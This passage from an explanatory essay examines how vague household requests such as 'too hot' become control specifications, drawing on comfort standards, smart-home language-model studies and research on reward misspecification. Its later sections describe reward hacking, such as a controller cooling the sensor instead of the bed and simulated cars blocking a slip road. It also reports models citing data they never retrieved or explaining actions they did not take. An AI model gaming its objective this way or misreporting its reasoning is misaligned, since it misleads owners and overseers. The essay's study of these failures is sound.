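| Predicted dissatisfied at 26 °C | 8% | 25% |
| Temperature at which the vote reaches 0.5 | 26.4 °C | 23.8 °C |

So the model gives a number for "too hot", and for a lightly dressed office worker it is close to the 26 °C of the earlier examples. The number is only partly an empirical finding, because physics and the chamber experiments connect temperature to the vote, but a committee decides how many dissatisfied people to accept. If it accepted 15% instead of 10%, the summer limit would rise to about 27 °C.

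For people in summer clothing, the predicted vote is 0.68 at afternoon A's peak of 27.0 °C, which is outside the common range, and 0.44 at afternoon B's peak of 26.2 °C, which is inside it. Both predictions assume that people have reached a steady state at the peak temperature, but 8 or 15 minutes is hardly enough time for that.

The strictest class may be too narrow to be useful. Analyses of field data suggest that occupants can't distinguish it from the looser classes, and ordinary errors in the six inputs can be as large as the entire range that class allows.

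### The model in real buildings

*Analysis of the accuracy on PMV* (Cheung, Schiavon and colleagues, 2019) tested the PMV model on the ASHRAE Global Thermal Comfort Database II, which combines more than 50 field studies from around the world. In 56,771 cases, there was both a person's rating of how warm they felt and a prediction from the model. The prediction matched the person's rating on the seven-category scale 34% of the time.

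The model did better than picking a category at random, which would have been right 14% of the time. But "neutral" made up 41% of the votes by Cheung and colleagues' counts, so always answering "neutral", without using any of the six measurements, would have beaten the model.

The model was also wrong about the average vote of a group, which is what Fanger designed it to predict. Individual votes would scatter around the average even if the model were right. But where it predicted "warm", people on average felt only slightly warm. Where it predicted "neutral", which implies that about 5% are dissatisfied, about 25% of votes called the conditions unacceptable. That is a large gap, even though "unacceptable" doesn't mean quite the same as "dissatisfied".

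Most of the error comes from predicting how warm people feel from the conditions in the room. When Cheung and colleagues started from the sensation that people had reported, the second formula predicted the share of unacceptable votes to within 8 percentage points, for sensations from slightly cool to slightly warm. A controller can therefore predict whether occupants mind the conditions reasonably well from how warm they say they feel, and much better than from temperature, humidity and so on alone.

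They also tried predicting votes from air temperature alone. This was right 35% of the time with cut-offs based on engineering judgement, and 43% of the time with cut-offs chosen by a machine-learning program, whose "neutral" category ran from 18 to 30 °C. The higher figure is only slightly better than always predicting "neutral". A single temperature reading therefore reveals little about how a stranger feels across most of the range of a household thermostat.

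Some of the error may come from the inputs. Researchers usually estimate activity and clothing, and Cheung and colleagues couldn't separate errors in those estimates from errors in the model. Chairs can also add insulation, and *Investigating current trends in clothing insulation* (2021) notes that the database doesn't record whether its clothing figures include it. A home controller would have the same difficulty, with no researcher there to help.

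Accuracy hardly varied with climate, ranging from 31% in tropical places to 35% in temperate ones. It was lowest in homes, at 25%, possibly because people at home can open a window or change their clothes. Preferences did vary with climate. People who felt neutral were the least likely to find the conditions unacceptable in temperate climates, but in tropical, arid and continental climates it was people who felt slightly cool. A room in those climates can feel neutral and still be warmer than its occupants would like, so even a perfect prediction of sensation wouldn't determine what counts as "too hot".

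The temperature people find comfortable also changes with the season. Cheung and colleagues review field studies in which people in naturally ventilated buildings felt neutral in conditions that the model rates as cool in winter and warm in summer. This is why some standards let the comfortable range in such buildings rise and fall with the outdoor temperature.

The 2025 edition of the ISO standard no longer contains the earlier text on adaptation and diversity. According to ISO's final draft, this material moved to a separate guideline, and the standard tells designers to use the two documents together. An engineer who reads only the formula will therefore miss the advice on how people differ.

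### One person at a time

If averages predict individuals badly, one remedy is a personal comfort model, which is fitted to one person's own answers, often together with readings from a watch or ring. According to *From Thermal Preference Prediction to Adaptive Thermal Intervention* (2026), research from 2020 to 2025 found such models more than 30–50% more accurate than the predicted mean vote. This suggests that individuals have regular preferences that the average hides.

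A stricter test had less encouraging results. Hirsch, Ceplak and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Thermal Comfort Cohort Models*, gave 72 office workers a smartwatch, a smart ring and two room sensors for four weeks. The watch prompted them seven times a day to say whether they would prefer to be cooler, warmer or unchanged. The median personal model correctly predicted 78% of the worker's answers, but always predicting the most common answer in the training data scored 75%, because most people wanted no change most of the time.

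One participant in an older dataset from Singapore, which Hirsch and colleagues also analysed, answered "no change" 225 times out of 231. The personal model for this participant was right 97% of the time but missed all six occasions when the person wanted a change, which are the ones that matter for a thermostat.

Hirsch and colleagues therefore also used a score that gives all three answers equal weight, however rare they are. Random guessing scores about 0.33 if the answers are equally common.

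| | Singapore, 20 people, 6 months | New study, 72 people, 4 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| One model for everybody | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Personal models | 0.51 | 0.41 |

Personal models performed best on both datasets, so people differ in ways a model can learn, but these models still scored far below a perfect 1. Grouping similar people to save effort, for example by personality or satisfaction with life, did no better than the single model on the new data. A questionnaire given when someone moves in is therefore unlikely to replace a record of what they find too hot.

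Part of the difficulty is that useful answers are scarce. The new study collected an average of 110 answers per person, but only about seven were of the rarest kind, and 38 of the 72 people gave fewer than five of those. Even after interrupting its owner for a month, a system may have recorded only a handful of moments when they wanted the room cooler.

People may still have thresholds despite these results, which fit best with a broad band of temperatures in which a person wants nothing changed, and with edges that move with clothing, activity and the season. Someone in the middle of that band has no number in mind because they don't need one. At the edges they have a definite reaction, such as reaching for the control, but the temperature may be different each time.

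### Likely, very likely and most

Studies of other vague words also find regular patterns without a single shared number. In *Adverbs as Multipliers* (1959), Norman Cliff had students rate how favourable or unfavourable adjectives were, with and without adverbs. An adverb seemed to multiply an adjective's distance from the neutral point, by about 0.5 for "slightly" and about 1.25 for "very".

If the same rule held for temperature, two people could agree on it and still mean different temperatures by "very hot". For someone with a neutral point of 22 °C who finds 28 °C hot, "very hot" would be 22 + 1.25 × 6 = 29.5 °C. For someone with a neutral point of 24 °C who finds 27 °C hot, it would be about 27.8 °C. Converting "very hot" to a temperature therefore also requires each person's neutral point and the temperature that person finds hot.

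Frederick Mosteller and Cleo Youtz's *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions* (1990) collected 20 studies in which people gave numbers for 52 expressions such as "likely" and "rarely". The average for most expressions varied only modestly from one study to the next, although the participants ranged from students to doctors and science writers. "Possible" was an exception because it meant clearly different things to different people. Mosteller and Youtz also found that adding "very" roughly halves the distance to 0 or 100%. For example, if "likely" means 70%, "very likely" means about 85%.

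Stable averages would help someone compile a dictionary of vague words, but they don't show that individuals agree. If one doctor takes "likely" to mean 60% and another takes it to mean 80%, their average is 70%, the same as if both had said 70%. A patient who hears the word from one doctor can't tell from the average what that doctor means.

In *Most quantifiers have many meanings* (2024), Ramotowska and colleagues estimated where each participant placed the boundary for words such as "few", "many" and "most". They separated this from how gradual the boundary was and how often the participant made a mistake. The boundaries differed between speakers of the same language, so mistakes alone did not explain the disagreement.

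People agree much more readily on order than on exact numbers. Nearly everyone puts "very likely" above "likely", and anyone who finds 26 °C too hot will find 27 °C too hot in the same situation. Such agreement isn't enough to set a threshold in a formula, because two people who rank every temperature identically can still disagree about where "too hot" begins.

However, a controller can use relative judgments directly if the person is there to make them. A remote control with "warmer" and "cooler" buttons doesn't need a definition of "too hot". The designer still has to choose a step size, perhaps half a degree, but if it is badly chosen, the owner only has to make an extra press. This works less well at night, or when the owner has gone out and left the controller to run on its own.

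### One thermostat, several people

Sharing a room creates a problem that would remain even if everyone had an exact number in mind. Suppose three colleagues share an office and know for certain that their ideal temperatures are 23, 24 and 28 °C. There are several reasonable ways to choose a setpoint:

| Aim | Setpoint | Distance from each person's ideal |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest total distance | 24 °C | 1, 0 and 4 °C |
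| Smallest total of squared distances | 25 °C | 2, 1 and 3 °C |
| Smallest distance for the worst-off person | 25.5 °C | 2.5, 1.5 and 2.5 °C |

The right row depends on whether one large discomfort is worse than several small ones. People can disagree about that even when they agree about every temperature, so further measurements of the three people would not settle it.

The rules also differ in how easily someone can manipulate them. If the colleague who likes 28 °C claimed to want 35 °C, the first setpoint would stay at 24 °C, because it is the middle of the three requests. The second would rise to 27.3 °C and the third to 29 °C. A system that averages the numbers people report gives them a reason to exaggerate.

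In a shared room, "Don't let the room get too hot" could also mean either too hot for anyone or too hot for most people. If one colleague is too hot above 24.5 °C and another is too cold below 25.5 °C, no temperature suits both, so a formula that requires everyone to be comfortable can't be satisfied. Writing one that protects only the majority requires deciding whose discomfort to disregard. Comfort standards take the second approach when they accept 10% of people being dissatisfied, although the percentage doesn't identify which people.

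Both colleagues could be comfortable at the same temperature if they dressed differently. In the calculation for seated office work, changing from summer to winter clothing lowered the upper limit by 2.6 °C, which is more than the one-degree gap between them. The cold colleague can put on a jumper, but the hot one can remove only so much clothing, which is a reason to favour the cooler setting. In summer, however, that setting means paying for extra electricity to cool the room to a temperature at which one of them needs a jumper.

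Another solution is to give each person their own controls. In *Personal Comfort Systems Study Collects Data To Better Predict Occupant Thermal Comfort*, McGowan (2017) describes a field study in which 40 people used individually controlled office chairs and reported 96% thermal acceptability. With such chairs, the shared thermostat only has to keep the air within the range that the chairs can correct, rather than match anyone's ideal temperature.

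## Can a language model supply the number?

Most people accept a range of temperatures, so a language model that fills in a missing number only has to pick a temperature the owner would accept, which is much easier than finding the owner's exact threshold. Its guesses should also be consistent. An owner will be annoyed if "a bit cooler" means one degree tonight and four degrees tomorrow, or if "slightly cooler" does something quite different from "a bit cooler".

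### Ten words for how much more

Tabach (2026), in *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, tested how Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025, turns vague adverbs into numbers. In an imaginary staffing plan, architects divided their time among three activities. The model read a request to increase the time for innovation, then used a software tool to set the new share. Tabach tested ten adverbs, from "slightly" through "moderately" to "drastically". When a request gave an exact number instead, the model set that number, so the tool itself worked.

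The first set of runs used a request that architects spend slightly (or drastically, and so on) more time on innovation, with no mention of the current share. Tabach ran each version 30 times, and the ten words gave only five different medians. "Slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" produced 50% in every run. "Moderately" produced a lower share, 45%, possibly because the model treated it as advice to be moderate. "Drastically" and "dramatically" both had a median of 70%.

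The 50% is hard to interpret because "slightly more" describes a change from a current value, and without that value no reader could work out the new share. Tabach also didn't test the request without an adverb, so 50% may be the model's response to any request for more.

In the second set, the request included the current share, which ranged from 0% to 89%. Tabach reports that the starting share accounted for about 78% of the variation in the ranking of the results, and the word for about 8%. These figures come from separate tests, and part of the difference arises because the result includes the starting share. Suppose "slightly" always added 2 percentage points and "drastically" always added 10. They would give 12% and 20% from a start of 10%, and 52% and 60% from a start of 50%. The starting share would still explain most of the variation in the results, even though each word had a fixed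 meaning.

The size of the changes is better evidence that the words' meanings shifted. When innovation started at 0% or 5%, the stronger words gave shares about 40 points higher than the weaker ones. From 50%, the difference was only 5 points, and from 75%, all ten words gave 80%. It makes sense for changes to shrink as the share nears 100%, but from 75% it could still have risen 25 points, and it rose only 5 whether the word was "slightly" or "drastically". When the starting share was 25% or lower, the word affected the result far more than the starting share did.

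The oddest results came at 89%, where the model often didn't change anything:

| Word | Runs in which the model changed the share, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| slightly, marginally, somewhat, mildly, moderately | 30 each |
| considerably, substantially, significantly | 0 each |
| dramatically | 1 |
| drastically | 28 |

When the model didn't act, the reason given in its output was usually that the shares had to add up to 100%. "Drastically" typically raised the share to about 91%, as if it meant "as much as possible", while "dramatically" almost always left it unchanged.

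Tabach did all of this twice, once with the model's randomness setting at zero and once at 0.7, for 6,620 runs in total. The main patterns hardly changed. When the wording and the starting share stayed the same, the model's answers were usually within a point or two of each other, but they varied much more when a near-synonym replaced one word.

The test used one small model and one imaginary task, with no physical system and no requests to decrease anything. It also didn't compare the model with people, who may not distinguish "slightly" from "somewhat" either, and who don't share a single scale for such words. Tabach plans to test both people and other models. A larger model might well do better, but a designer who wants to connect one to a heater can easily run the same kind of test on it first.

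### As soon as possible

Vague words about time can cause more serious trouble, because a missing deadline may go unnoticed until the machine is late. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2025) presents Req2LTL, which translates aerospace requirements into linear temporal logic. A language model breaks each requirement into a tree of conditions and time relations, and fixed rules turn the tree into a formula. On 112 requirements for two spacecraft systems, GPT-4o got 49 formulas right by itself and 99 as part of Req2LTL. The researchers attribute the remaining 13 errors to ambiguity or missing context in the requirements.

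In one of these 13, a control system has to start adjusting its heading "as soon as possible" after it receives a command, and ultimately bring the deviation below 2 degrees. In simplified form, Req2LTL wrote:

G(command → (F adjusting ∧ F (deviation < 2)))

F means "eventually", so a controller that waits an hour before adjusting still satisfies the formula. The corrected version replaces the first F with X, which means "at the next step".

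Neither version quite matches the phrase. F allows any delay, and X allows only one step, even if the equipment needs two steps to start up. How soon is possible depends on the hardware, which the sentence doesn't describe. Linear temporal logic has no clock times, so the researchers left requirements with explicit deadlines out of the test. The test therefore can't show whether the system would have chosen a sensible number of seconds.

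It does show that a better translator can remove most other errors and still fail when information is missing. The structured method fixed 50 of GPT-4o's 63 mistakes. People then corrected the last 13 within ten minutes using a diagram of the tree, which suggests that the problem is easy for someone who knows what the requirement is for. But even the two specialists who independently wrote each reference formula sometimes disagreed at first, and the team had to discuss those cases.

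Req2LTL's formula for "as soon as possible" was also well formed. Nothing in it shows that the model had to guess, and a monitor checking the formula would accept almost any delay.

### Which answer counts as correct?

Requests to a home assistant are usually vaguer than aerospace requirements, and several responses may be equally good. Researchers measuring a model's accuracy therefore have to decide which responses count as correct, and their choices affect what the scores mean.

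In *Sasha*, King, Yu and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 a list of the devices in a home and a request such as "make it cozy in here". They generated 120 plans from 40 requests and three imaginary homes, and five people rated a description of each plan. For "help me wind down", GPT-4 dimmed the lights, turned down the speaker and set the thermostat to 68 °F (20 °C), and the raters liked it. Ratings were consistently high for 47% of the plans but varied widely for another 40%.

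One of the plans people disagreed about was GPT-4's response to "turn off the thermostat when I don't need it", which was to turn it off when the living room was within a comfortable range. This replaces one vague phrase with another, but one rater was very satisfied with it. People can easily approve of "a comfortable range" without noticing that it includes no temperature.

King and colleagues also measured whether each plan used relevant devices. This measure doesn't account for the settings, so a plan that set the thermostat to 30 °C for the night would score as well as one that set it to 18 °C. When they analyzed the raters' comments, they did identify unsuitable settings as a type of failure, such as turning the lights to full brightness regardless of the time of day.

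In *AdaHome*, Lim, Li and Stein (2026) used a second language model to judge responses to requests with more than one acceptable answer. Its verdicts agreed well with the researchers' on a sample of 48. Their system, which runs a small model on a home computer, passed 89% of the requests that depend on personal preference, such as "I want to relax". But the judge assessed only whether a response was reasonable in general, so a plan that most people would enjoy can pass even if this particular owner would hate it.

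AdaHome deals with that problem by showing users its plan before it acts on a request that depends on their preferences. However, Lim and colleagues give "The room is too hot" as an example of a request that AdaHome can resolve from context, without asking for confirmation. AdaHome also can't learn a preferred temperature, because its memory of the user's preferences stores only whether each device was on or off.

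Other researchers count only one answer as correct. In *PEC-Home*, Shan, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied how people shorten their requests as they get used to a listener. They generated home-control operations for 1,424 fictional people, each with personal settings, and had GPT-4o write four requests for each operation. The first specifies everything, for example that the bedroom air conditioner should run at 26 °C from 10 pm. By the fourth, the user just asks the assistant to take care of the air conditioner tonight. A response is correct if it includes the original operation.

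These are GPT-4o's scores for households with several users:

| What the request leaves out | Request alone | With a search of earlier conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 56% | 93% |
| The room | 5% | 93% |
| The room, the action and the settings | 1% | 76% |
| Everything except the device | 1% | 56% |

The 1% scores are little guide to GPT-4o's judgement. If the fictional user likes 26 °C, 25 °C counts as wrong, and the model can't work out which to choose from general knowledge about bedrooms. The much higher scores in the last column come from finding a number the user had already given. GPT-4o did somewhat worse when a user's preferences changed with conditions, scoring 51% on the shortest requests. Shan and colleagues left out models that reason at length before answering, because a home assistant has to respond quickly, so slower or newer models might use the history better.

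*Trail* (Masood, Vasisht and Gupta, 2026) also requires an exact match. Its system uses a model that scores a fixed list of options instead of writing text. It chooses a room, then a device, then an operation, so it can't invent a device that the home doesn't have. If the request is "make it a bit warmer" and the room is at 21 °C, the only accepted answer is 22 °C. Two general models got this right, but Trail chose 26 °C. An answer of 23 °C would also have been marked wrong, although many people would be happy with it.

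Trail refuses a request when its uncertainty about the room, device and operation is too high. It checks this before choosing a temperature, so it can refuse when it's unclear which lamp the user means, but not when it's unclear how warm "a bit warmer" is. It has the model pick the requested value between 16 and 30, even though the user didn't specify one.

Trail's accuracy fell as requests became less explicit:

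| Type of request | Trail's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original wording | 99% |
| Everyday wording, nothing left out | 89% |
| Device implied | 82% |
| Only the goal stated | 70% |

The last score depends partly on which responses the researchers count as correct. In one example, GPT-5 rewrites "Turn off the light in the kitchen" as "It is too bright in the kitchen". Dimming the light would be a sensible response, but only switching it off counts as correct. The scoring rule probably also helps explain why AdaHome scored only 20% when Masood and colleagues tested it on goal-only requests, although their requests and underlying model differed from those used by Lim and colleagues.

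The tests for Trail also mostly avoid requests with missing numbers. GPT-5 is instructed to keep every number in a request, because "a number the sentence drops is a number nothing can recover". That is sensible when only one answer counts as correct, but it means that the 70% mainly measures whether Trail found the right device and action. A more direct test of a guessed temperature would be to leave it set for a night and see whether the owner changes it.

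### A controller with no written specification

A language model can also control the equipment directly, without writing a specification first. Rasheed, Ravik and San (2025), in *Large Language Models for Control*, connected GPT-4o to a small greenhouse with a heater, a fan and a live plant. The model received the current temperature, the outside temperature and the target, then set the heater power and turned the fan on or off. Some versions could also look up earlier runs or use a prediction model to test possible settings. Every version, including the one with no extra tools, followed the changing target reasonably well.

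The researchers then made the first priority "to have a minimal usage of the fan" and put matching the temperature second. All versions used the fan less. Those with prediction models reduced its use most clearly, but they fell behind when the target temperature dropped, because the fan was the main way to cool the greenhouse. Rasheed and colleagues see it as a strength that an operator can change the controller's priorities with a sentence instead of redesigning a cost function.

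But the sentence doesn't specify how much temperature error is acceptable to save a minute of fan time. Østensen, Mino Calero and colleagues (2026) gave nearly the same wording to five models, which had to follow a changing target for about six hours in the same kind of enclosure. The three largest had all kept the average error below 1 °C without the fan instruction. With it, they behaved quite differently:

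- Qwen-3 used the fan less and still kept the average error to about 0.1 °C.
- GPT-4o used it less than Qwen-3 did, but was slow to cool the enclosure after each peak.
- Mistral hardly used it at all, and the temperature kept rising.

Østensen and colleagues describe Mistral's behaviour as a failure to balance two goals. It clearly wasn't what they wanted, but it may be the most literal reading of what they wrote. The smallest possible use of a fan is none, so if minimising use is the first priority, the temperature matters only when choosing between plans that never turn the fan on. A similar instruction about the heater left Mistral's enclosure an average of 6.5 °C from the target.

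The three models therefore made three different trade-offs between fan use and temperature in response to the same sentence. An owner can read and change a written weight, such as €0.30 per degree-hour. When a model controls the system directly, someone has to run the system to measure the trade-off. That measurement may not hold in different weather, and a new version of the model could change the trade-off even if nobody edits the instruction.

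Rasheed and colleagues argue that direct control is still easy to audit, because the system can record the instruction, the data the model looked up, its decision and its stated reasons. In one convincing example, GPT-4o had to warm the greenhouse from 28.4 to 31 °C with earlier runs as a guide, but it never retrieved the temperature data. It set the heater to 75%, turned on the fan and cited "historical data" anyway. The mistake was obvious from the log, and the researchers suggest blocking any action that lacks the required data.

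A log is useful for finding out what went wrong, but it covers only decisions the model has already made. With a formula, an engineer can check thousands of simulated afternoons before installing the controller. Simulation without a specification also produces thousands of temperature records, but someone still has to decide which are acceptable.

A model's stated reasons can be misleading too. Østensen and colleagues warn that a model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its decision. In one example, a small model wrote that no action was needed but turned on the fan. In another, GPT-4o wrote that it could "slightly reduce" the heater setting from 0.70, then chose 0.50, a cut of more than a quarter. An operator who read only the explanation would probably have expected a much smaller change.

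Some of these problems have a fairly simple remedy. Rasheed and colleagues recommend adding hard safety checks around the model's output, which could work like the 32 °C limit for the baby's cot. Even with such a limit, the trade-off between fan use and temperature below it is still hidden.

### When a guess is good enough

For many household requests, guessing a number is better than asking for one. Suppose 100 people ask for a room to be "a bit cooler", and lowering the temperature by one degree suits 80 of them. If the system asks everyone for a number and each answer takes ten seconds, answering takes 1,000 seconds in total. If it lowers the temperature by one degree and the other 20 people each take five seconds to say "more" or "less", the corrections take 100 seconds.

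This works because the person is in the room, notices the error quickly and can reverse it. Those conditions don't hold for a spacecraft that starts adjusting its heading too late, or for a baby asleep in a room that slowly becomes too warm. In cases like these, a plausible default can be worse than an error message, because the error makes someone look for the missing number.

Someone who is there to correct a guess still has to know that the system made one. An owner who hears "cooling to 24 °C" can correct the temperature immediately, but one who hears only "OK" may wait twenty minutes before realising that the assistant chose the wrong temperature. Announcing one temperature is easy, but a full specification can contain a dozen assumptions about sensors, time limits and exceptions, and few people would listen to them all.

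A translator could instead label where each number came from. In "at most 26 °C, for no longer than 10 minutes", it might mark 26 as the owner's figure and 10 as its own guess. The owner would then know which number to check first, and an engineer investigating a hot bedroom wouldn't mistake the 10 minutes for the owner's request.

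## What happens when a slightly wrong specification is optimised?

Many owners will never check the 10 minutes, even if the translator labels it as its own guess. Often this does little harm. If the owner wanted 25.5 °C and the controller is set to 26 °C, the room will be about half a degree too warm, and a better thermostat will only hold it closer to 26 °C.

A small error in a specification can have a large effect. A slightly wrong weight can change the system's behaviour abruptly, as with the heat penalty that stopped all extra cooling once electricity cost more than €0.375 per kWh. If a specification measures slightly the wrong thing, a better optimiser can make the result worse. A plan can get the top score because it is good for the owner or because its score is too high. The more plans an optimiser compares, the more likely it is to find one whose score is far too high. Researchers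 call this reward hacking.

### Cooling the sensor

Suppose a bedroom would reach 29 °C on a hot afternoon without cooling. The controller minimises the electricity bill plus a penalty of €0.30 for each degree-hour above 26 °C, measured at the sensor. Electricity costs €0.30 per kWh, and each degree of cooling for the whole room takes 0.8 kWh an hour. The air conditioner has a motorised louvre that can aim cold air at the sensor.

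| Plan for one hour | Sensor | Bed | Electricity | Heat penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cooling | 29 °C | 29 °C | €0 | €0.90 | €0.90 |
| Cool the whole room | 26 °C | 26 °C | €0.72 | €0 | €0.72 |
| Aim cold air at the sensor | 26 °C | 28.5 °C | €0.10 | €0 | €0.10 |

The controller aims the air at the sensor and cools the sleeper by only half a degree. The formula "always at most 26 °C" has the same problem, because the last two plans both satisfy it and the last is cheaper.

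An engineer who tried only the first two plans would have found that the sensor's readings always agreed with conditions in the bed. Without the louvre, that would have remained true, and the sensor would have been a good proxy.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) uses a toy task with a slightly wrong reward. A simulated robot should water all the tomatoes in a garden, but its reward counts the tomatoes that look watered. Stepping on the sprinkler square makes dry tomatoes look watered, so a robot that maximises this reward never waters them all.

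Under ordinary human driving, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes, according to *Correlated Proxies* (2024). But when a program controlled some of the cars and maximised average speed, it did worse than typical human driving on the intended measure.

### Stronger agents, worse results

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested this on four simulated tasks: controlling cars in traffic, setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. For each task, they defined a "true" reward and trained programs on a proxy that differed from it in one of three ways: it gave a goal the wrong weight, used the wrong quantities to represent it, or measured the right quantity over too small an area.

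They then made the programs more capable, mainly by using neural networks 100 to 10,000 times larger, and checked whether the true reward fell.

| Task | Flaw in the proxy | Kind of flaw | Did the true reward fall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | penalises acceleration too little | weight | no |
| Traffic | penalises lane changes too little | weight | yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | uses average speed for commute time | quantity | yes, suddenly |
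| Traffic | measures speed only near a merge | place | yes, suddenly |
| Pandemic | penalises harm to health too little | weight | no |
| Pandemic | ignores political cost | quantity | yes, suddenly |
| Riverraid | gives smooth movement too little weight | weight | no |
| Riverraid | rewards survival with little shooting, not points | quantity | no |
| Insulin | uses health risk for treatment cost | quantity | yes, gradually |

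In the average-speed case, cars had to merge onto a motorway from a slip road. The smaller networks let the controlled car merge, which slowed the others slightly. The larger ones stopped it on the slip road, which can produce a higher average speed. For example, if ten cars travel at 20 m/s while an eleventh stands still, their average speed is 18.2 m/s. If the eleventh car merges and all of them slow to 17 m/s, the average is only 17 m/s. Stopping the car therefore scores higher, even though its passengers never get to work.

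A wrong weight did damage in one case out of four, and a wrong quantity or place in four out of five. This suggests that a roughly right number is often good enough if it applies to the right thing. Nine cases are too few to establish a rule, though, and Pan and colleagues chose how large each error was. An error that seems harmless may also do damage later. In the game, when the weight on smooth movement was wrong, using larger networks caused no harm, but training for longer eventually did.

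Greater capability didn't always hurt. When programs were rewarded for surviving without shooting, larger networks flew better, stayed alive longer and so collected more points. But some programs found a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level while the game carried on, which let them survive without shooting.

Which reward researchers call "true" also determines what counts as a failure. In the insulin task, the larger networks reduced the patient's health risk, but the extra insulin cost more than the hospital visits it prevented. Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure because they took the view of a patient who needs the cheapest treatment. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues later used the same simulator but made low cost the proxy and good health the goal, which most patients would probably prefer.

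More worryingly, four of the five declines were sudden. An engineer testing a series of slightly larger networks might have seen the true reward hold steady until the controller switched to a different strategy. Even a clearly positive correlation between the proxy and the true reward gave little protection, because the true reward could still fall.

These programs were small by current standards, but the same failures occur in newer work. In the 2025 versions of the tasks, the controlled cars still block the slip road, and a pandemic controller whose reward omits political cost keeps restrictions high when infections are low.

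Having language models write the rewards hasn't removed the problem. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) introduces a system that writes rewards from a description of the task and generates its own measure of success. Its average candidate reward failed, so it needed many runs to find a good one. In their later work on EARS, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that giving a model a very detailed description of the goal often led to no better a reward than giving it no description.

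### One collision every 110 metres

Errors of this size also appear in rewards that experts wrote for driverless cars. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, examined 19 publications and studied ten of them in detail. They proposed eight checks that an engineer can mostly make without training a car:

1. Does the reward pay for a style of driving, such as staying in the centre of the lane, instead of for results?
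2. Does it rank two trips in an order that people would reject?
3. How much risk of a collision does it accept before it scores driving below staying parked?
4. Does a trained car do something undesirable that the reward encourages?
5. Does the reward omit a result that matters, such as the passengers' comfort?
6. Does it count the same result twice?
7. Did the designers adjust it by trial and error until the car behaved well?
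8. Does the published description leave out details, such as how long a time step lasts?

A bad answer to one of the first four questions means the reward has a fault, but for the others it is only a warning.

For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that never leaves its parking space. Nine of the ten rewards allowed this comparison, and seven of those nine scored the crash higher. One reward gives up to 5 points for every tenth of a second of driving and deducts 10 for a collision, so about two tenths of a second of good driving offset the deduction for a crash.

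The third check converts a reward's weights into a distance. Take a reward for crossing an intersection, which gives −0.01 for every 0.2 seconds, −10 for a collision and +1 for reaching the other side. Knox and colleagues assume a crossing of 20 metres that takes 4 seconds, with a time limit of 20 seconds:

- A successful crossing scores 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.
- A crash halfway across scores −10 − 0.1 = −10.1.
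- A car that stays put until time runs out scores −1.

If p is the share of attempts that succeed, driving scores the same as staying put when 0.8p − 10.1(1 − p) = −1. This gives p = 0.835, or about five successful crossings for each crash. Adding the half-crossing that ends in the crash gives 5.6 crossings, or 0.11 km, per collision. A car that crashes slightly less often than once every 110 metres therefore scores better than one that doesn't drive.

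This reward was one of the two that passed the second check. By the researchers' rough estimate, none of the nine rewards required a car to be safer than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver. One of the nine was for a racing game, which they don't hold to any real-world safety standard.

By the same calculation, the designers would have to raise the penalty from 10 to about 9 million to make driving worthwhile only above 100,000 km per collision. Few people would guess that from the original formula. If the time limit is 60 seconds instead of 20 and nothing else changes, staying put scores −3 and driving is worthwhile above just 47 metres per collision. An engineer could easily change the time limit without thinking of it as a safety setting.

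Designers use small penalties because a car that loses 9 million points for each crash early in training will quickly learn not to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the car improves. But all eight research teams that told Knox and colleagues how they designed their rewards had used trial and error, which tends to produce numbers that suit the training program. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no other comprehensive method for validating driving rewards, and notes that driving is too complex for some of these checks to be practical by hand.

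### What the objective leaves out

A designer could set every weight correctly and still forget something. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, analyse this case mathematically. They assume that:

- a person cares about several attributes of the world and always wants more of each
- the attributes compete for limited resources
- the written objective leaves out at least one attribute and never changes
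- the machine pursues the objective as far as it can

Their first theorem is that if the machine settles into a final state, every attribute omitted from the specification is at its lowest possible level. If any of them were higher, the machine could lower it and use the freed resources to improve its score.

Suppose a bedroom's owner cares about coolness, dry air, quiet and fresh air, and total satisfaction is the sum of these four values. As in one of the paper's illustrations, the squares of the values can add up to at most 100. No value can fall below 0. The written objective includes only coolness and dry air.

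| Coolness and dry air (each) | Quiet and fresh air (each) | Written objective | Owner's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The controller starts at the top row and moves down. At first it helps, because the room was hot and damp, and quiet enough to tolerate some more noise. An owner who judged the controller by its first week would have been pleased. After the second row it does harm, although its own score continues to rise.

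The loss is small in this example because quiet and fresh air can't fall below 0. The second theorem gives conditions under which the loss has no limit. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, which happens if each attribute matters less the more of it there is. At least one omitted attribute must also be able to fall far enough. The person's total then eventually drops below any level you choose, whichever attributes the objective includes.

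The result doesn't predict how fast this happens, and a real controller may stop long before then. It also doesn't apply where an attribute can't fall very far. For example, the owner may value quiet, but a compressor has a maximum noise level.

### Extra limits

One remedy is to add hard limits on whatever the objective leaves out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if a machine keeps all the omitted attributes at their starting levels, and the objective values the included attributes as the person does, any increase in the machine's score also makes the person better off.

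This can be too strict. In the bedroom example, holding quiet and fresh air at 7 each uses 98 of the 100 units, so coolness and dry air can't rise above 1. The owner's total stays at 16, although 20 was possible. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also acknowledge that it is hard to know what to hold constant when the list of omitted attributes is long and unknown.

A limit also has to use a different measurement from the objective. A hard limit of 26 °C at the wall sensor would not rule out the louvre plan, but a limit of 27 °C at a second thermometer by the bed would, though it would not prevent stale air.

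### The written reward as evidence

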